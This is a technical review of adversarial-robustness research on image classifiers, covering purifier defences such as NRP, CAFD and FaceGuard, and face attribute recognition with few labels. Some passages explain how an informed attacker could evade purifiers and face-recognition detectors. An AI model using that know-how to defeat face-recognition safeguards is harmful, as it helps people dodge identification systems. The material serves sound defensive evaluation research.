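Against the adversarially trained classifier, these attacks succeeded 16.1% and 18.8% of the time. The attack that ignored the purifier succeeded 17.8% of the time, so knowing about the defence barely helped the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues treat that pattern as a reason to suspect that an attack is weak. The adversarial images were also still made using a different classifier, so this is a transfer test.

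The second test, in an appendix, attacks the purifier itself. The defender adds random noise to each image before cleaning it, and the attacker runs ten-step PGD at 16/255, again with BPDA. On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 with NRP had 63.0% accuracy under this attack, compared with 55.7% for the adversarially trained network and 0.7% for an undefended one. Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.3% to 73.5% with NRP, despite the claim in the same appendix that the method does not reduce it.

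The 63.0% is best read as an upper limit. The attack was targeted, with a wrong class chosen at random for each image, and with 1,000 classes, reaching a particular class is usually much harder than causing any error. Ten steps is also few for an attack on a purifier, and the paper does not mention averaging gradients over the random noise. BPDA was also an odd choice, since the attacker can use NRP's exact gradient, as with APE-GAN.

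### How a purifier can lower robustness

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, gave the attacker full access to both the purifier and the classifier, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They retrained a smaller version of NRP for CIFAR-10 and put it in front of adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifiers. JATP, in the last row, is their own purifier.

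| Purifier | TRADES classifier, AutoAttack | PGD-trained classifier, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.10% | 43.29% |
| APE-GAN | 16.35% | 27.35% |
| HGD | 17.36% | 7.86% |
| NRP | 18.51% | 13.71% |
| JATP | 43.25% | 41.65% |

Adding NRP cut the TRADES classifier's robust accuracy by more than half. Clean accuracy did not reveal this loss, since the PGD-trained classifier's clean accuracy was 82.4% both with and without NRP. A builder who tested only on clean images and transfer attacks could therefore deploy a purifier that makes a robust classifier much weaker against an informed attacker.

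A linear example shows how the same purifier can help against one attacker and do harm against another. Suppose the classifier's score has a slope of 3 along direction a and 1 along a perpendicular direction b. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move the bare classifier's score by √(3² + 1²) × ε = 3.16ε. Now add a purifier that removes every change along a but multiplies changes along b by 4, because nothing in its training discouraged this. The attack designed for the bare classifier then moves the score by only 1.26ε, and the defence appears to work. An attacker who knows the purifier puts the whole budget into b and moves the score by 4ε, about a quarter more than without the purifier.

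Zhou and colleagues saw this kind of amplification in real images. The attacked images were an average distance of 7.5 from the originals before cleaning and 18.7 after. Carlini and Wagner had found the same effect in APE-GAN four years earlier. Zhou's group suggest that it occurs because the purifier trains on attacks against the classifier alone and because its loss does not penalise its own sensitivity to attack. Retraining APE-GAN and HGD on attacks against the whole system restored some, but not all, of the lost robustness.

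JATP addresses both causes. Each training step finds an attack that passes through the purifier and distorts the classifier's features as much as possible. The purifier then learns to lower three losses: a classification loss, the distance between the features of clean and attacked images, and a pixel loss. The classifier's weights stay fixed. The paper calls the first two losses an "adversarial loss", but JATP has no discriminator or GAN loss. Its classification loss also requires labels.

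Even JATP only brought robust accuracy back to roughly the level of the classifier alone. In a variant, Zhou's group trained the purifier together with one classifier and then used it with others. Against 40-step PGD, this purifier reached 43.89% on the PGD-trained classifier, 0.6 points higher than with no purifier. On two other classifiers, accuracy was slightly lower than with no purifier. These results give little reason to add a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier when the attacker may have full access.

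The test does not cover the original ImageNet version of NRP, which was larger and trained on different images. Other groups have tested NRP on ImageNet, with mixed results. *NCIS* (2021), which proposes a competing purifier, reports that NRP did worse than in its original paper and, in most cases, worse than a smoothing method called GS. It suggests, as one explanation, that NRP's training loss does not prepare it for some types of attack.

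Transfer attacks have improved too. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reports a success rate of over 86.5% against NRP. In *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022), the attacker trains an autoencoder on a self-supervised pretext task and uses it to create perturbations. These fool NRP-protected models more often than perturbations from earlier methods.

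NRP did better in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022). A new transfer attack raised the average success rate by 5.5% against a group of robust classifiers, but by only 0.8% against adversarially trained classifiers whose inputs NRP had cleaned. The paper describes NRP combined with adversarial training as a much stronger defence. This is consistent with the collapse Zhou's group measured, because a transfer attack can exploit the purifier's weak directions only if it happens to find them. NRP may help an owner who can keep both networks secret, but it is likely to do harm if the weights are published.

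### Denoising class activation features

An earlier paper from the same group, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, applies NRP's recipe to features that matter more directly for the decision. The last convolutional layer of a classifier produces a number of feature channels, f₁, …, f_K. The output layer gives each channel a weight w_k for the predicted class. The products

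φ_k = f_k × w_k

are the class activation features. Adding them up gives a map of which parts of the image support the predicted class. An attack that barely shows in the pixels can change this map a great deal.

The training attack maximises the ℓ2 distance between the class activation features of the clean image and those of its altered version. It uses the class that the network predicts, so it needs no true labels. The denoiser, called CAFD, then learns to reverse the damage by lowering

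1,000 × feature distance + 0.005 × GAN loss

on CIFAR-10. The GAN loss is relativistic, as in NRP, but there is no pixel loss. In the version with the best results, the feature distance compares the channels and the class weights separately.

CAFD looked excellent when attacks at 8/255 targeted only the classifier. A CIFAR-10 classifier with CAFD kept 87.2% accuracy under PGD and 88.2% under AutoAttack. In the same comparison, an adversarially trained classifier kept 69.4% under AutoAttack, far above 57.1%, the best result without extra data in 2020. The attacked images therefore almost certainly came from a different, undefended network, which means adversarial training was also tested only on transferred attacks.

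Zhou and colleagues also report results for an attacker with access to the denoiser. The next table gives accuracy under PGD for a VGG-19 classifier with CAFD.

| What the attacker uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A similar denoiser, trained by the attacker | 43.2% |
| The real denoiser, with BPDA for 20 steps | 48.8% |
| The real denoiser, with exact gradients | 4.8% |

Attacking with the exact gradient removed almost all the robustness that remained under BPDA. The attacker who built a copy of the denoiser also did slightly better than the attacker who had the real one but used BPDA. Both of Naseer's tests of NRP against an informed attacker relied on BPDA, and NRP has the same one-pass design, so the 63.0% on ImageNet could also overstate robustness. Zhou's group state that CAFD stops protecting once the attacker has access to it, and list this as the first problem to solve.

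### FaceGuard

A face recognition system compares the features of two photographs and accepts them as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. In an obfuscation attack, people alter a photograph of themselves so that it no longer matches the one on file. *FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) is a defence against this attack, made of four parts that are trained together.

The first part is a generator G, which receives a face x and a random vector z and returns a perturbation. The altered face is x + G(x, z). Four losses shape it:

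- The obfuscation loss lowers the similarity between the features of x and those of the altered face, as judged by FaceNet, a face recognition network.
- A size loss penalises perturbations above a set length.
- A diversity loss rewards different perturbations for different values of z.
- A GAN loss, with its own discriminator, keeps the altered face realistic.

The ordinary GAN loss in FaceGuard therefore improves the training attacks and has no direct role in cleaning.

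The second part is a detector, a small network that learns to tell real faces from the generator's altered ones. The third is a purifier, which predicts the perturbation and subtracts it. Its training loss is

10 × feature recovery loss + 1 × image loss + 1 × bonafide loss.

The feature recovery loss makes the cleaned face match the original, as measured by FaceNet. The image loss keeps the cleaned face close to the original and the correction small. The bonafide loss trains the purifier to produce faces that the detector rates as real. The fourth part locates the altered regions by displaying the purifier's correction as a heat map, so it needs no network of its own.

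The bonafide loss resembles a GAN loss with the detector as the discriminator, but the detector trains only on real faces and attacked faces, never on cleaned ones. The purifier could therefore learn to produce faces that the detector classifies as real but that still carry traces of the attack, and the detector would not adapt.

The detector checks each photograph first. If it finds no attack, the photograph goes straight to the face recogniser. Otherwise, the purifier cleans the photograph before it reaches the recogniser. This avoids NRP's drawback on clean images, since almost none of them go through the purifier.

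Deb and colleagues trained the system on 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. They tested it on 9,164 pictures of 1,680 people from LFW, a collection of press photographs of faces. Six attacks altered each picture to evade ArcFace, a different recogniser from the one used in training. Three of the attacks, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, follow gradients. AdvFaces and SemanticAdv alter facial features with generative networks, and GFLM warps the face.

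The detector classified 99.81% of pictures correctly on average. It wrongly flagged 28 of the 9,164 real faces and missed 46 of the 54,984 attacked ones; 44 of those 46 were warped faces. The table below shows how often ArcFace recognised that two photographs showed the same person, at a threshold where it wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs of different people.

| Defence | Real faces | Attacked faces, average of six attacks |
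|---|---|---|
| None | 99.82% | 34.27% |
| MagNet | 94.47% | 38.32% |
| Defense-GAN | 96.78% | 39.21% |
| NRP | 97.54% | 61.44% |
| FaceGuard | 99.81% | 77.46% |

NRP came second, which is useful evidence for it because an outside group ran the test. Part of FaceGuard's advantage on real faces comes from its detector, and adding the same detector to NRP would probably remove most of that difference. The comparison with adversarial training is harder to interpret. The four robust training methods in the study recognised only 11% to 18% of attacked faces, fewer than ArcFace did without any defence. Deb and colleagues attribute this to damage to ArcFace's features, but adversarial training makes image classifiers more accurate under attack, so the training runs may have gone wrong.

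All six attacks targeted only ArcFace, and the study reports none that took FaceGuard into account. An attacker who knew about FaceGuard could defeat it in either of two ways. The first is to fool ArcFace while keeping the detector's score below the alarm threshold, so that the purifier never runs. The second is to use a perturbation that triggers the alarm but still fools ArcFace after purification.

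One of the study's experiments suggests that the first way deserves a proper test. When Deb's group used the detector as the GAN's discriminator, so that the generator trained to fool it, the detector's accuracy on AdvFaces fell from 99.84% to 50.00%, no better than guessing. That detector kept learning alongside the generator, so the experiment was not an attack on the finished system. Still, the high detection rates depend on a generator that does not try to evade the detector, whereas a real attacker would.

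The variety of the generator's attacks seems to matter. A detector trained on the six known attacks identified 91.7% of AdvFaces pictures correctly. Accuracy was 95.4% with a generator but no diversity loss, and 99.8% with both. It was only 52.0% when Deb's group finished training the generator before training the detector on its output, evidently because a finished generator produces too narrow a range of attacks, while one that is still learning keeps changing them. These results support training a detector on a changing source of attacks, but they don't concern the purifier.

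### What the GAN loss added

None of these studies ran a four-arm comparison against an informed attacker. The next table shows what each reports about removing one loss from its purifier.

| Purifier | Without the GAN loss | Without the feature loss | Attacks in this comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRP | Not reported | Training failed to reach a useful result | Transfer from other networks |
| CAFD | Slightly lower accuracy | Much lower accuracy | Aimed at the classifier only |
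| FaceGuard | Not reported | Not reported | None |

Naseer and colleagues found that a relativistic GAN loss worked better than an ordinary one, and that removing the pixel loss reduced performance slightly. Neither result shows whether the purifier needs a GAN loss. They also varied the training attack. A purifier trained to remove random noise could not stop the transfer attack, and one trained on FGSM images did somewhat better, but both did worse than NRP. The label-free feature attack therefore contributes to NRP's results against transfer attacks.

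CAFD provides the only direct evidence on the GAN loss. Removing that loss lowered accuracy slightly, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to lost texture detail. They also trained a version with a pixel loss and the GAN loss but no feature loss, and it gave much weaker protection. So against attackers who ignore the denoiser, the feature loss provides most of the protection and the GAN loss slightly improves image quality. When PGD used exact gradients, the complete system kept only 4.8% accuracy, so neither loss gave much protection against that attack.

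Better texture might still contribute to robustness, as it seemed to in the compression models that Räber's group tested. But they compared whole compression systems, and a GAN loss with a weight of 0.005 may not have the same effect. Testing this would require attacking two versions of NRP, one with the critic and one without, through their exact gradients.

The ablations also leave some self-supervision in every version, because the training images come from the label-free attack. A GAN-only arm would have to be trained on attacks that use labels, as APE-GAN is, with the same network and number of images. A full four-arm comparison would require training three purifiers at 28 hours each, or about 84 hours on four graphics cards. AutoAttack can run directly on each finished system as long as the purifier adds no random noise, so the tests would take much less computation than those for diffusion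 purifiers.

### Later work

In *A Self-Supervised Purification Mechanism for Adversarial Samples*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2022) share NRP's aim of combining the strength of adversarial training with a purifier that works across vision tasks. They claim better results than earlier methods on several datasets. The record of NRP and CAFD suggests that this claim deserves little weight unless the attacks used exact gradients through the purifier.

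No image-classification defence from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a self-supervised loss with a GAN loss. The closest recent design is *RemedyGS* (2025), which protects software that builds three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The attacker adds textures that greatly increase the computation needed to build the scene. The purifier's loss combines a pixel difference, a perceptual difference and a GAN loss, much like NRP's, but RemedyGS has no pretext task and defends against wasted computing time.

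Other recent purifiers use self-supervision or a reconstruction loss without a GAN. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses an autoencoder to clean graph data. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) trains an image purifier to minimise the pixel difference between its output and the clean image, and presents this as an alternative to diffusion. *PurSAMERE* cleans images with the kind of model used in diffusion, and also trains the classifier on cleaned images so that it adapts to the purifier's errors.

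## Small-sample face attribute recognition as evidence

Face attribute recognition means predicting traits such as smiling, wearing a hat or having black hair from a photograph of a face. CelebA, the most widely used dataset, has 202,599 photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. Labelling that many faces is slow and expensive, so in the small-sample version a network learns from a few dozen or a few hundred labelled faces and many unlabelled ones.

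*SPL-Net* (Yan, Shu and colleagues, 2023) uses a self-supervised pretext task and a GAN-style loss for small-sample face attribute recognition. The paper calls the GAN-style loss "adversarial training", but that loss involves a discriminator, and no one attacks an image during training. The system is most useful when labels are scarce, and Schmidt's group had shown that robust classifiers can need far more training examples than ordinary ones. Readers may therefore be tempted to cite the paper as support for a combined defence, especially given its use of the term "adversarial training".

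### How SPL-Net trains

In the first stage, the network trains on CelebA's 162,770 training photographs without their attribute labels. It has a shared trunk, a ResNet-18, and four branches for the whole face and its upper, middle and lower parts. It learns three tasks together:

- **Patch rotation.** The training program cuts a face into nine tiles and rotates one of them by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The network predicts which tile was rotated and by how much, so a blind guess is right one time in 27. The program also crops each tile and alters its colours separately, because otherwise the network could find the rotated tile from broken edges.
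- **Patch segmentation.** The network assigns every pixel in a random crop to one of 19 classes, such as hair, nose or left eye.
- **Component classification.** The network predicts which of these 19 components take up most of the same crop.

Only the rotation task is self-supervised. The training targets for the other two tasks come from BiSeNetV2, a separate network that divides a face into its parts. It was pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on faces in which people had labelled every pixel. Yan's group used the same number of pixel-labelled faces for BiSeNetV2 as attribute-labelled faces for the main network. A result "with 33 labels" therefore relies on 33 faces with 40 attribute labels each, plus 33 faces with pixel labels.

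The GAN-style loss deals with a side effect of training on crops, which is that the whole-face branch never sees a whole face in the first stage. Write u for the merged features of the three local branches, v for the features of the whole-face branch, and D for the discriminator's estimate that a set of features is of the merged kind. Training solves

minimise over D, maximise over the whole-face branch: −average of log D(u) − average of log(1 − D(v)).

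The discriminator learns to give u high values and v low ones, and the whole-face branch learns to produce features that the discriminator scores as merged ones. If D(v) rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the second term rises from 0.11 to 0.69. The system has no generator for face images.

In the second stage, new output layers for the 40 attributes replace the task heads, and the network is fine-tuned on whole labelled faces. The discriminator is not used in this stage or afterwards. The finished classifier is an ordinary network, and an attacker could compute its exact gradient.

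### The gains with few labels

Yan and colleagues trained many variants of the system and averaged each result over ten runs. The next table shows their accuracy on unaltered CelebA test images, averaged over the 40 attributes, at three different numbers of labelled faces.

| Version | 33 faces | 325 faces | 162,770 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18, no first stage | 76.34% | 82.16% | 90.90% |
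| With the four branches, no first stage | 76.92% | 83.97% | 91.49% |
| Rotation task only | 78.38% | 85.25% | 91.70% |
| All three tasks, no GAN-style loss | 78.89% | 86.68% | 91.66% |
| All three tasks, L2 loss in place of the GAN-style loss | 78.01% | 85.84% | 89.64% |
| Full system | 79.33% | 87.02% | 91.78% |

With 33 labelled faces, the full system gained 3.0 points over the plain network, and the rotation task alone gained 2.0. With 325 labelled faces, the gains were 4.9 and 3.1 points. Self-supervision therefore accounts for most of the improvement, which shrinks to 0.9 points when every training face has labels.

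SimCLR, a general contrastive method that uses neither a face-parsing network nor a GAN-style loss, did almost as well as SPL-Net, reaching 79.22% with 33 labelled faces and 86.24% with 325. On two other face datasets, LFWA and MAAD, the contrastive method MoCo came within 0.2 points of the full SPL-Net system with the fewest labels. SPL-Net is smaller, however, with 21.7 million weights after the first stage compared with SimCLR's 35.3 million.

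Accuracy also depends on how many pixel-labelled faces are used to train the face-parsing network. *Learning Spatial-Semantic Relationship for Facial Attribute Recognition With Limited Labeled Data* (Shu, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes SSPL, an earlier system from the same group that uses the same three tasks without the separate region branches or the GAN-style loss. Yan and colleagues ran SSPL with two face-parsing networks, one trained on all the pixel-labelled faces in CelebA-HQ and the other on the same small number as SPL-Net. The extra pixel labels raised accuracy from 77.88% to 78.21% with 33 attribute-labelled faces, and from 87.10% to 88.84% with 1,627.

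### Always guessing the commoner value

Most CelebA attributes are rare, so a program can score well without using the image. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, measured this by giving every test face the more common value of each attribute. The average accuracy was 80.04% (19.96% error).

All of the results with 33 labelled faces are below that figure, including the full system's 79.33%. The comparison slightly favours guessing, since the more common values came from the full training set. With only 33 faces to count, a guesser would sometimes pick the wrong value, but mainly for attributes that are split almost evenly, where the mistake barely lowers accuracy. SPL-Net may still recognise balanced attributes such as smiling, with false alarms on rare attributes cancelling the benefit, but its average accuracy can't show whether this happens. The full system's 3-point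 gain over the plain network still leaves it below guessing.

The results with 325 labelled faces are better evidence of learning. The full system is 7 points above guessing, while the plain network is only 2 points above. In one run for which Yan's group report results for each attribute, SPL-Net reached 94% for "male", 88% for "smiling" and 87% for "mouth open".

For the rarest attributes, however, that run shows no sign of learning. Every method, including SPL-Net, scored 98% for "bald", 97% for "grey hair" and 96% for "hat". Only 423 of the 19,962 test faces are bald, so answering "no" every time gives 97.9%. The labelled faces in that run included no bald people. Yan and colleagues suggest that the network could still predict baldness because of its pre-training and because baldness is correlated with being male, but the simpler explanation is that all the networks answered "no" every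 time.

### What the GAN-style loss added

With 33 labelled faces, accuracy was 0.44 points lower without the GAN-style loss. The drop was similar on the other two datasets at their smallest label counts: 0.58 points on LFWA and 0.56 on MAAD. A small benefit from the loss is therefore plausible, but according to the paper's list of variants, the version without it also lacks the whole-face branch, so the difference could come from the branch, the loss or both.

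That list has errors of its own. It marks the whole-face branch as missing from the L2 version too, although the L2 loss is defined on that branch's features. If the L2 version does have the branch, it is the fairer comparison, and the GAN-style loss beats it by 1.32 points with 33 faces. But the L2 version did 0.88 points worse than the version with no matching loss at all. Forcing the two sets of features to be identical seems to have made the results worse, so beating the L2 version doesn't show that matching the features is useful.

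The apparent benefit also varies erratically with the number of labels. On CelebA it was 0.44, 0.34, 0.12, 1.31, 1.60 and 0.12 points as the number of labelled faces rose from 33 to 162,770. The version without the loss was less accurate with 1,627 labelled faces than with 843, which suggests that something other than the loss affected its results. With 1,627 faces, a version trained only on the rotation and segmentation tasks was as accurate as the full system, at 88.97%.

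Yan and colleagues do not report how much their ten runs varied. The attribute-by-attribute run, which used 325 labelled faces, gives a rough idea, because nine of its eleven methods scored within 0.2 points of their ten-run averages. The other two, MoCo and SimCLR, were each more than a point off in opposite directions, and their rows may have been swapped. With 33 labelled faces, the choice of faces probably matters more, so the 0.44-point difference could be due to chance.

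The experiments come close to a four-arm comparison on clean accuracy. With component classification as the common starting point, three of the four arms exist for 33 labelled faces:

| Self-supervised rotation | GAN-style loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 76.95% |
| No | Yes | 77.23% |
| Yes | No | Not reported |
| Yes | Yes | 78.50% |

Without rotation, the GAN-style loss and the whole-face branch together added 0.28 points, and adding rotation raised the score by another 1.27. The combined gain would exceed the sum of the separate gains only if rotation without the GAN-style loss scored below 78.22%. Even with that result included, the comparison would cover only accuracy on clean inputs.

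### Self-supervised GANs

Other systems put the pretext task inside an actual GAN. The discriminator predicts both whether an image is real and how far it was rotated. The rotation task needs no labels, and it helps the discriminator keep features that describe image content while the generator keeps changing.

The features a GAN's discriminator learns can serve as an encoder for a classifier trained on only a few labelled images. A related semi-supervised design from 2016, which Yan and colleagues describe in their survey of earlier work, uses the discriminator itself as the classifier. It sorts real images into their classes and generated images into an additional "fake" class, so unlabelled images also contribute to training. Rob-GAN's discriminator has a similar double role, but Rob-GAN also attacks the training images. Without those attacks, nothing in the design makes the classifier's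 output stable under small changes to the pixels.

The other purpose is better image generation. A steadier discriminator may give the generator more useful feedback, and a generator that produces more varied images could be a better source of extra data for adversarial training. But Gowal's group found with StyleGAN2 that a better FID is not enough to make the images useful for this training, so a self-supervised GAN would need the same test under attack.

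GANs have also helped face attribute recognition more directly. FAN, a 2018 system in Yan's comparison, uses a GAN to produce simplified versions of faces that help it locate their parts. With all the CelebA labels, it reached 91.81% accuracy, level with SPL-Net's 91.78%. This accuracy was also measured on clean images.

### Attacks on face attribute classifiers

Yan and colleagues report no attack on SPL-Net or on any of the methods they compare it with. One of those methods, virtual adversarial training (VAT), does train on a form of adversarial input. It looks for the small change to an unlabelled image that most alters the network's output, then trains the network to change its output less. Its accuracy was only 72.13% with 33 labelled faces and 81.44% with 325, both below the plain network. The method most expected to be robust was among the least accurate with few labels, so a ranking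 by small-sample accuracy could be a poor guide to robustness.

The most detailed attack results for face attributes come from Rozsa and colleagues, who tested networks trained on all the CelebA labels. They compared 40 separate networks, one for each attribute, with MOON, a single network that predicts all 40. Their attack, the fast flipping attribute method (FFA), works on the network's score for one attribute, which is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". It follows the gradient that moves the score towards zero until the answer changes, and doesn't need the correct label.

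The quick version computes this direction once, doubles the step until the answer flips, and then searches backwards for the smallest change that still flips it. The iterative version recomputes the direction after every small step. An altered face counts as adversarial if its structural similarity to the original, measured after aligning the two images, is at least 0.95 out of 1. Neither version has a fixed perturbation budget, so the results are not comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255.

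Rozsa's group attacked 1,000 faces from the training set, for a total of 40,000 attribute decisions. The flip rates in the next table are shares of the decisions that were correct before the attack.

| Network | Correct before the attack | Flipped, quick FFA | Flipped, iterative FFA | Still correct after iterative FFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, squared-error loss | 90.5% | 36.6% | 59.7% | 36.5% |
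| Separate, softmax loss | 92.8% | 57.2% | 78.4% | 20.0% |
| MOON | 93.2% | 44.0% | 73.8% | 24.4% |

The last column is derived from the others. The three approaches have almost the same error on clean test images (9.20%, 9.30% and 9.06%), but very different flip rates. MOON is slightly more accurate than the separate squared-error networks but easier to attack.

Longer training did not help against quick FFA either. From the second pass through the training data to the end of training, the average test error of the squared-error networks fell from 9.78% to 9.20%, but the number of correct decisions that quick FFA could flip hardly changed, going from 13,621 to 13,268. For the softmax networks, that number rose from 16,371 to 21,218.

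These figures probably overstate the networks' robustness. When Rozsa and colleagues dropped the requirement that the altered face resemble the original, iterative FFA still flipped only 65.7% of the squared-error networks' correct decisions. When an attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, that is one of the signs of gradient masking. Gradients can be too small for an attack to follow even in networks like these, which were not designed to hide them.

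Resistance to adversarial images evidently depended on the particular network, not on the face attribute it recognised. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016), Rozsa, Günther and colleagues could not create a single adversarial image for attributes such as "wavy hair" and "wearing necklace". They concluded that the networks for some attributes were generally robust without adversarial training. Two years later, they could attack almost every attribute on MOON. Running a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack on the original networks would test whether they were robust at all.

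Predicting all the attributes with one network can also let an attack on one attribute change others. When iterative FFA changed MOON's prediction for "goatee", "moustache" or "sideburns", the prediction for "no beard" also changed in more than 70% of cases. With the separate networks, most changes to a targeted attribute left the others unchanged. SPL-Net also predicts all its attributes from shared features, and Yan and colleagues present its stronger correlations between related attributes as an advantage. If those correlations behave as they do in MOON, one perturbation could change several of SPL-Net's predictions.

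Some people would welcome such an attack on their own photographs. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) describes "attribute anonymity", in which a perturbation hides the attributes a person prefers not to share and preserves the rest. A service that reads facial attributes therefore has to expect altered photographs from ordinary users as well as attackers. FaceGuard's tests concern a person's identity, so they do not cover this case.

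### From label efficiency to robustness

A network can become more accurate with few labels without becoming harder to attack. Suppose pre-training raises a smiling face's score from 0.4 to 0.8, where zero is the decision boundary. If the gradient also doubles, an attack that used to move the score by 0.5 now moves it by 1.0, and the answer still flips. Robustness depends on how far the score is from the boundary relative to the gradient, which small-sample accuracy doesn't measure because it only counts how many faces are on the correct side.

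SPL-Net would at least need to include attacks in its second stage for its label efficiency to carry over to adversarial robustness. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network removed robustness even from adversarially pre-trained encoders, and SPL-Net has no attacks in either stage. As it stands, it would probably be no more robust than the networks that Rozsa's group attacked.

A shortage of labels would also have to be limiting robustness, as it was in Jiang's experiment with 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels. Pre-training helped there mainly by improving the guessed labels. SPL-Net could do the same for faces by labelling CelebA's unlabelled photographs for a second network, which would then go through adversarial training.

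Whether this works depends on the attribute. With 325 labelled faces, SPL-Net's predictions for "smiling" are 88% correct, which is probably good enough. For "bald", it seems to predict "no" every time, and a network trained on those predictions would learn to do the same. With 33 labelled faces, its predictions are on average no more accurate than always choosing the more common value.

SPL-Net's GAN-style loss makes the whole-face branch resemble the local branches on clean crops, which does not restrict how either behaves under attack. To use the loss as a defence, a designer could instead apply it to features from clean and attacked versions of the same faces, much as some defences apply a GAN loss to classifier outputs. SPL-Net's results do not show how well this would work, because its loss uses only unattacked images.

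Finally, the test would have to use a measure on which guessing the most common answer scores poorly. A program that always gives the more common value of each attribute ignores the image, so no perturbation can change its answers, and its robust accuracy on CelebA is 80.04% however large the perturbation. A defended network that kept 75% accuracy under attack could look impressive next to the undefended figures above and still be less accurate than this program. Adversarial training can lead a network to give the same answer for every image, as it did with the small networks that Mądry's group trained.

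Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on faces that have an attribute and the accuracy on faces that lack it, so constant guessing always scores 50%. For "bald", always answering "no" scores 97.9% on ordinary accuracy but 50% on balanced accuracy. An evaluator should report balanced accuracy under attack for each attribute, and state whether each perturbation is designed to change one attribute or as many as possible.

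AutoAttack also needs a small change for this task, because its DLR loss requires at least three scores and a yes-or-no attribute has fewer. Auto-PGD can optimise the attribute's own score instead, and Square Attack needs only a suitable score to lower.

A four-arm comparison of SPL-Net would need the same whole-face branch, pixel labels and adversarial fine-tuning in every version. With so few labels, the evaluator should also test every version on the same several random draws of labelled training faces, so that a lucky draw is not mistaken for an effect of either part.
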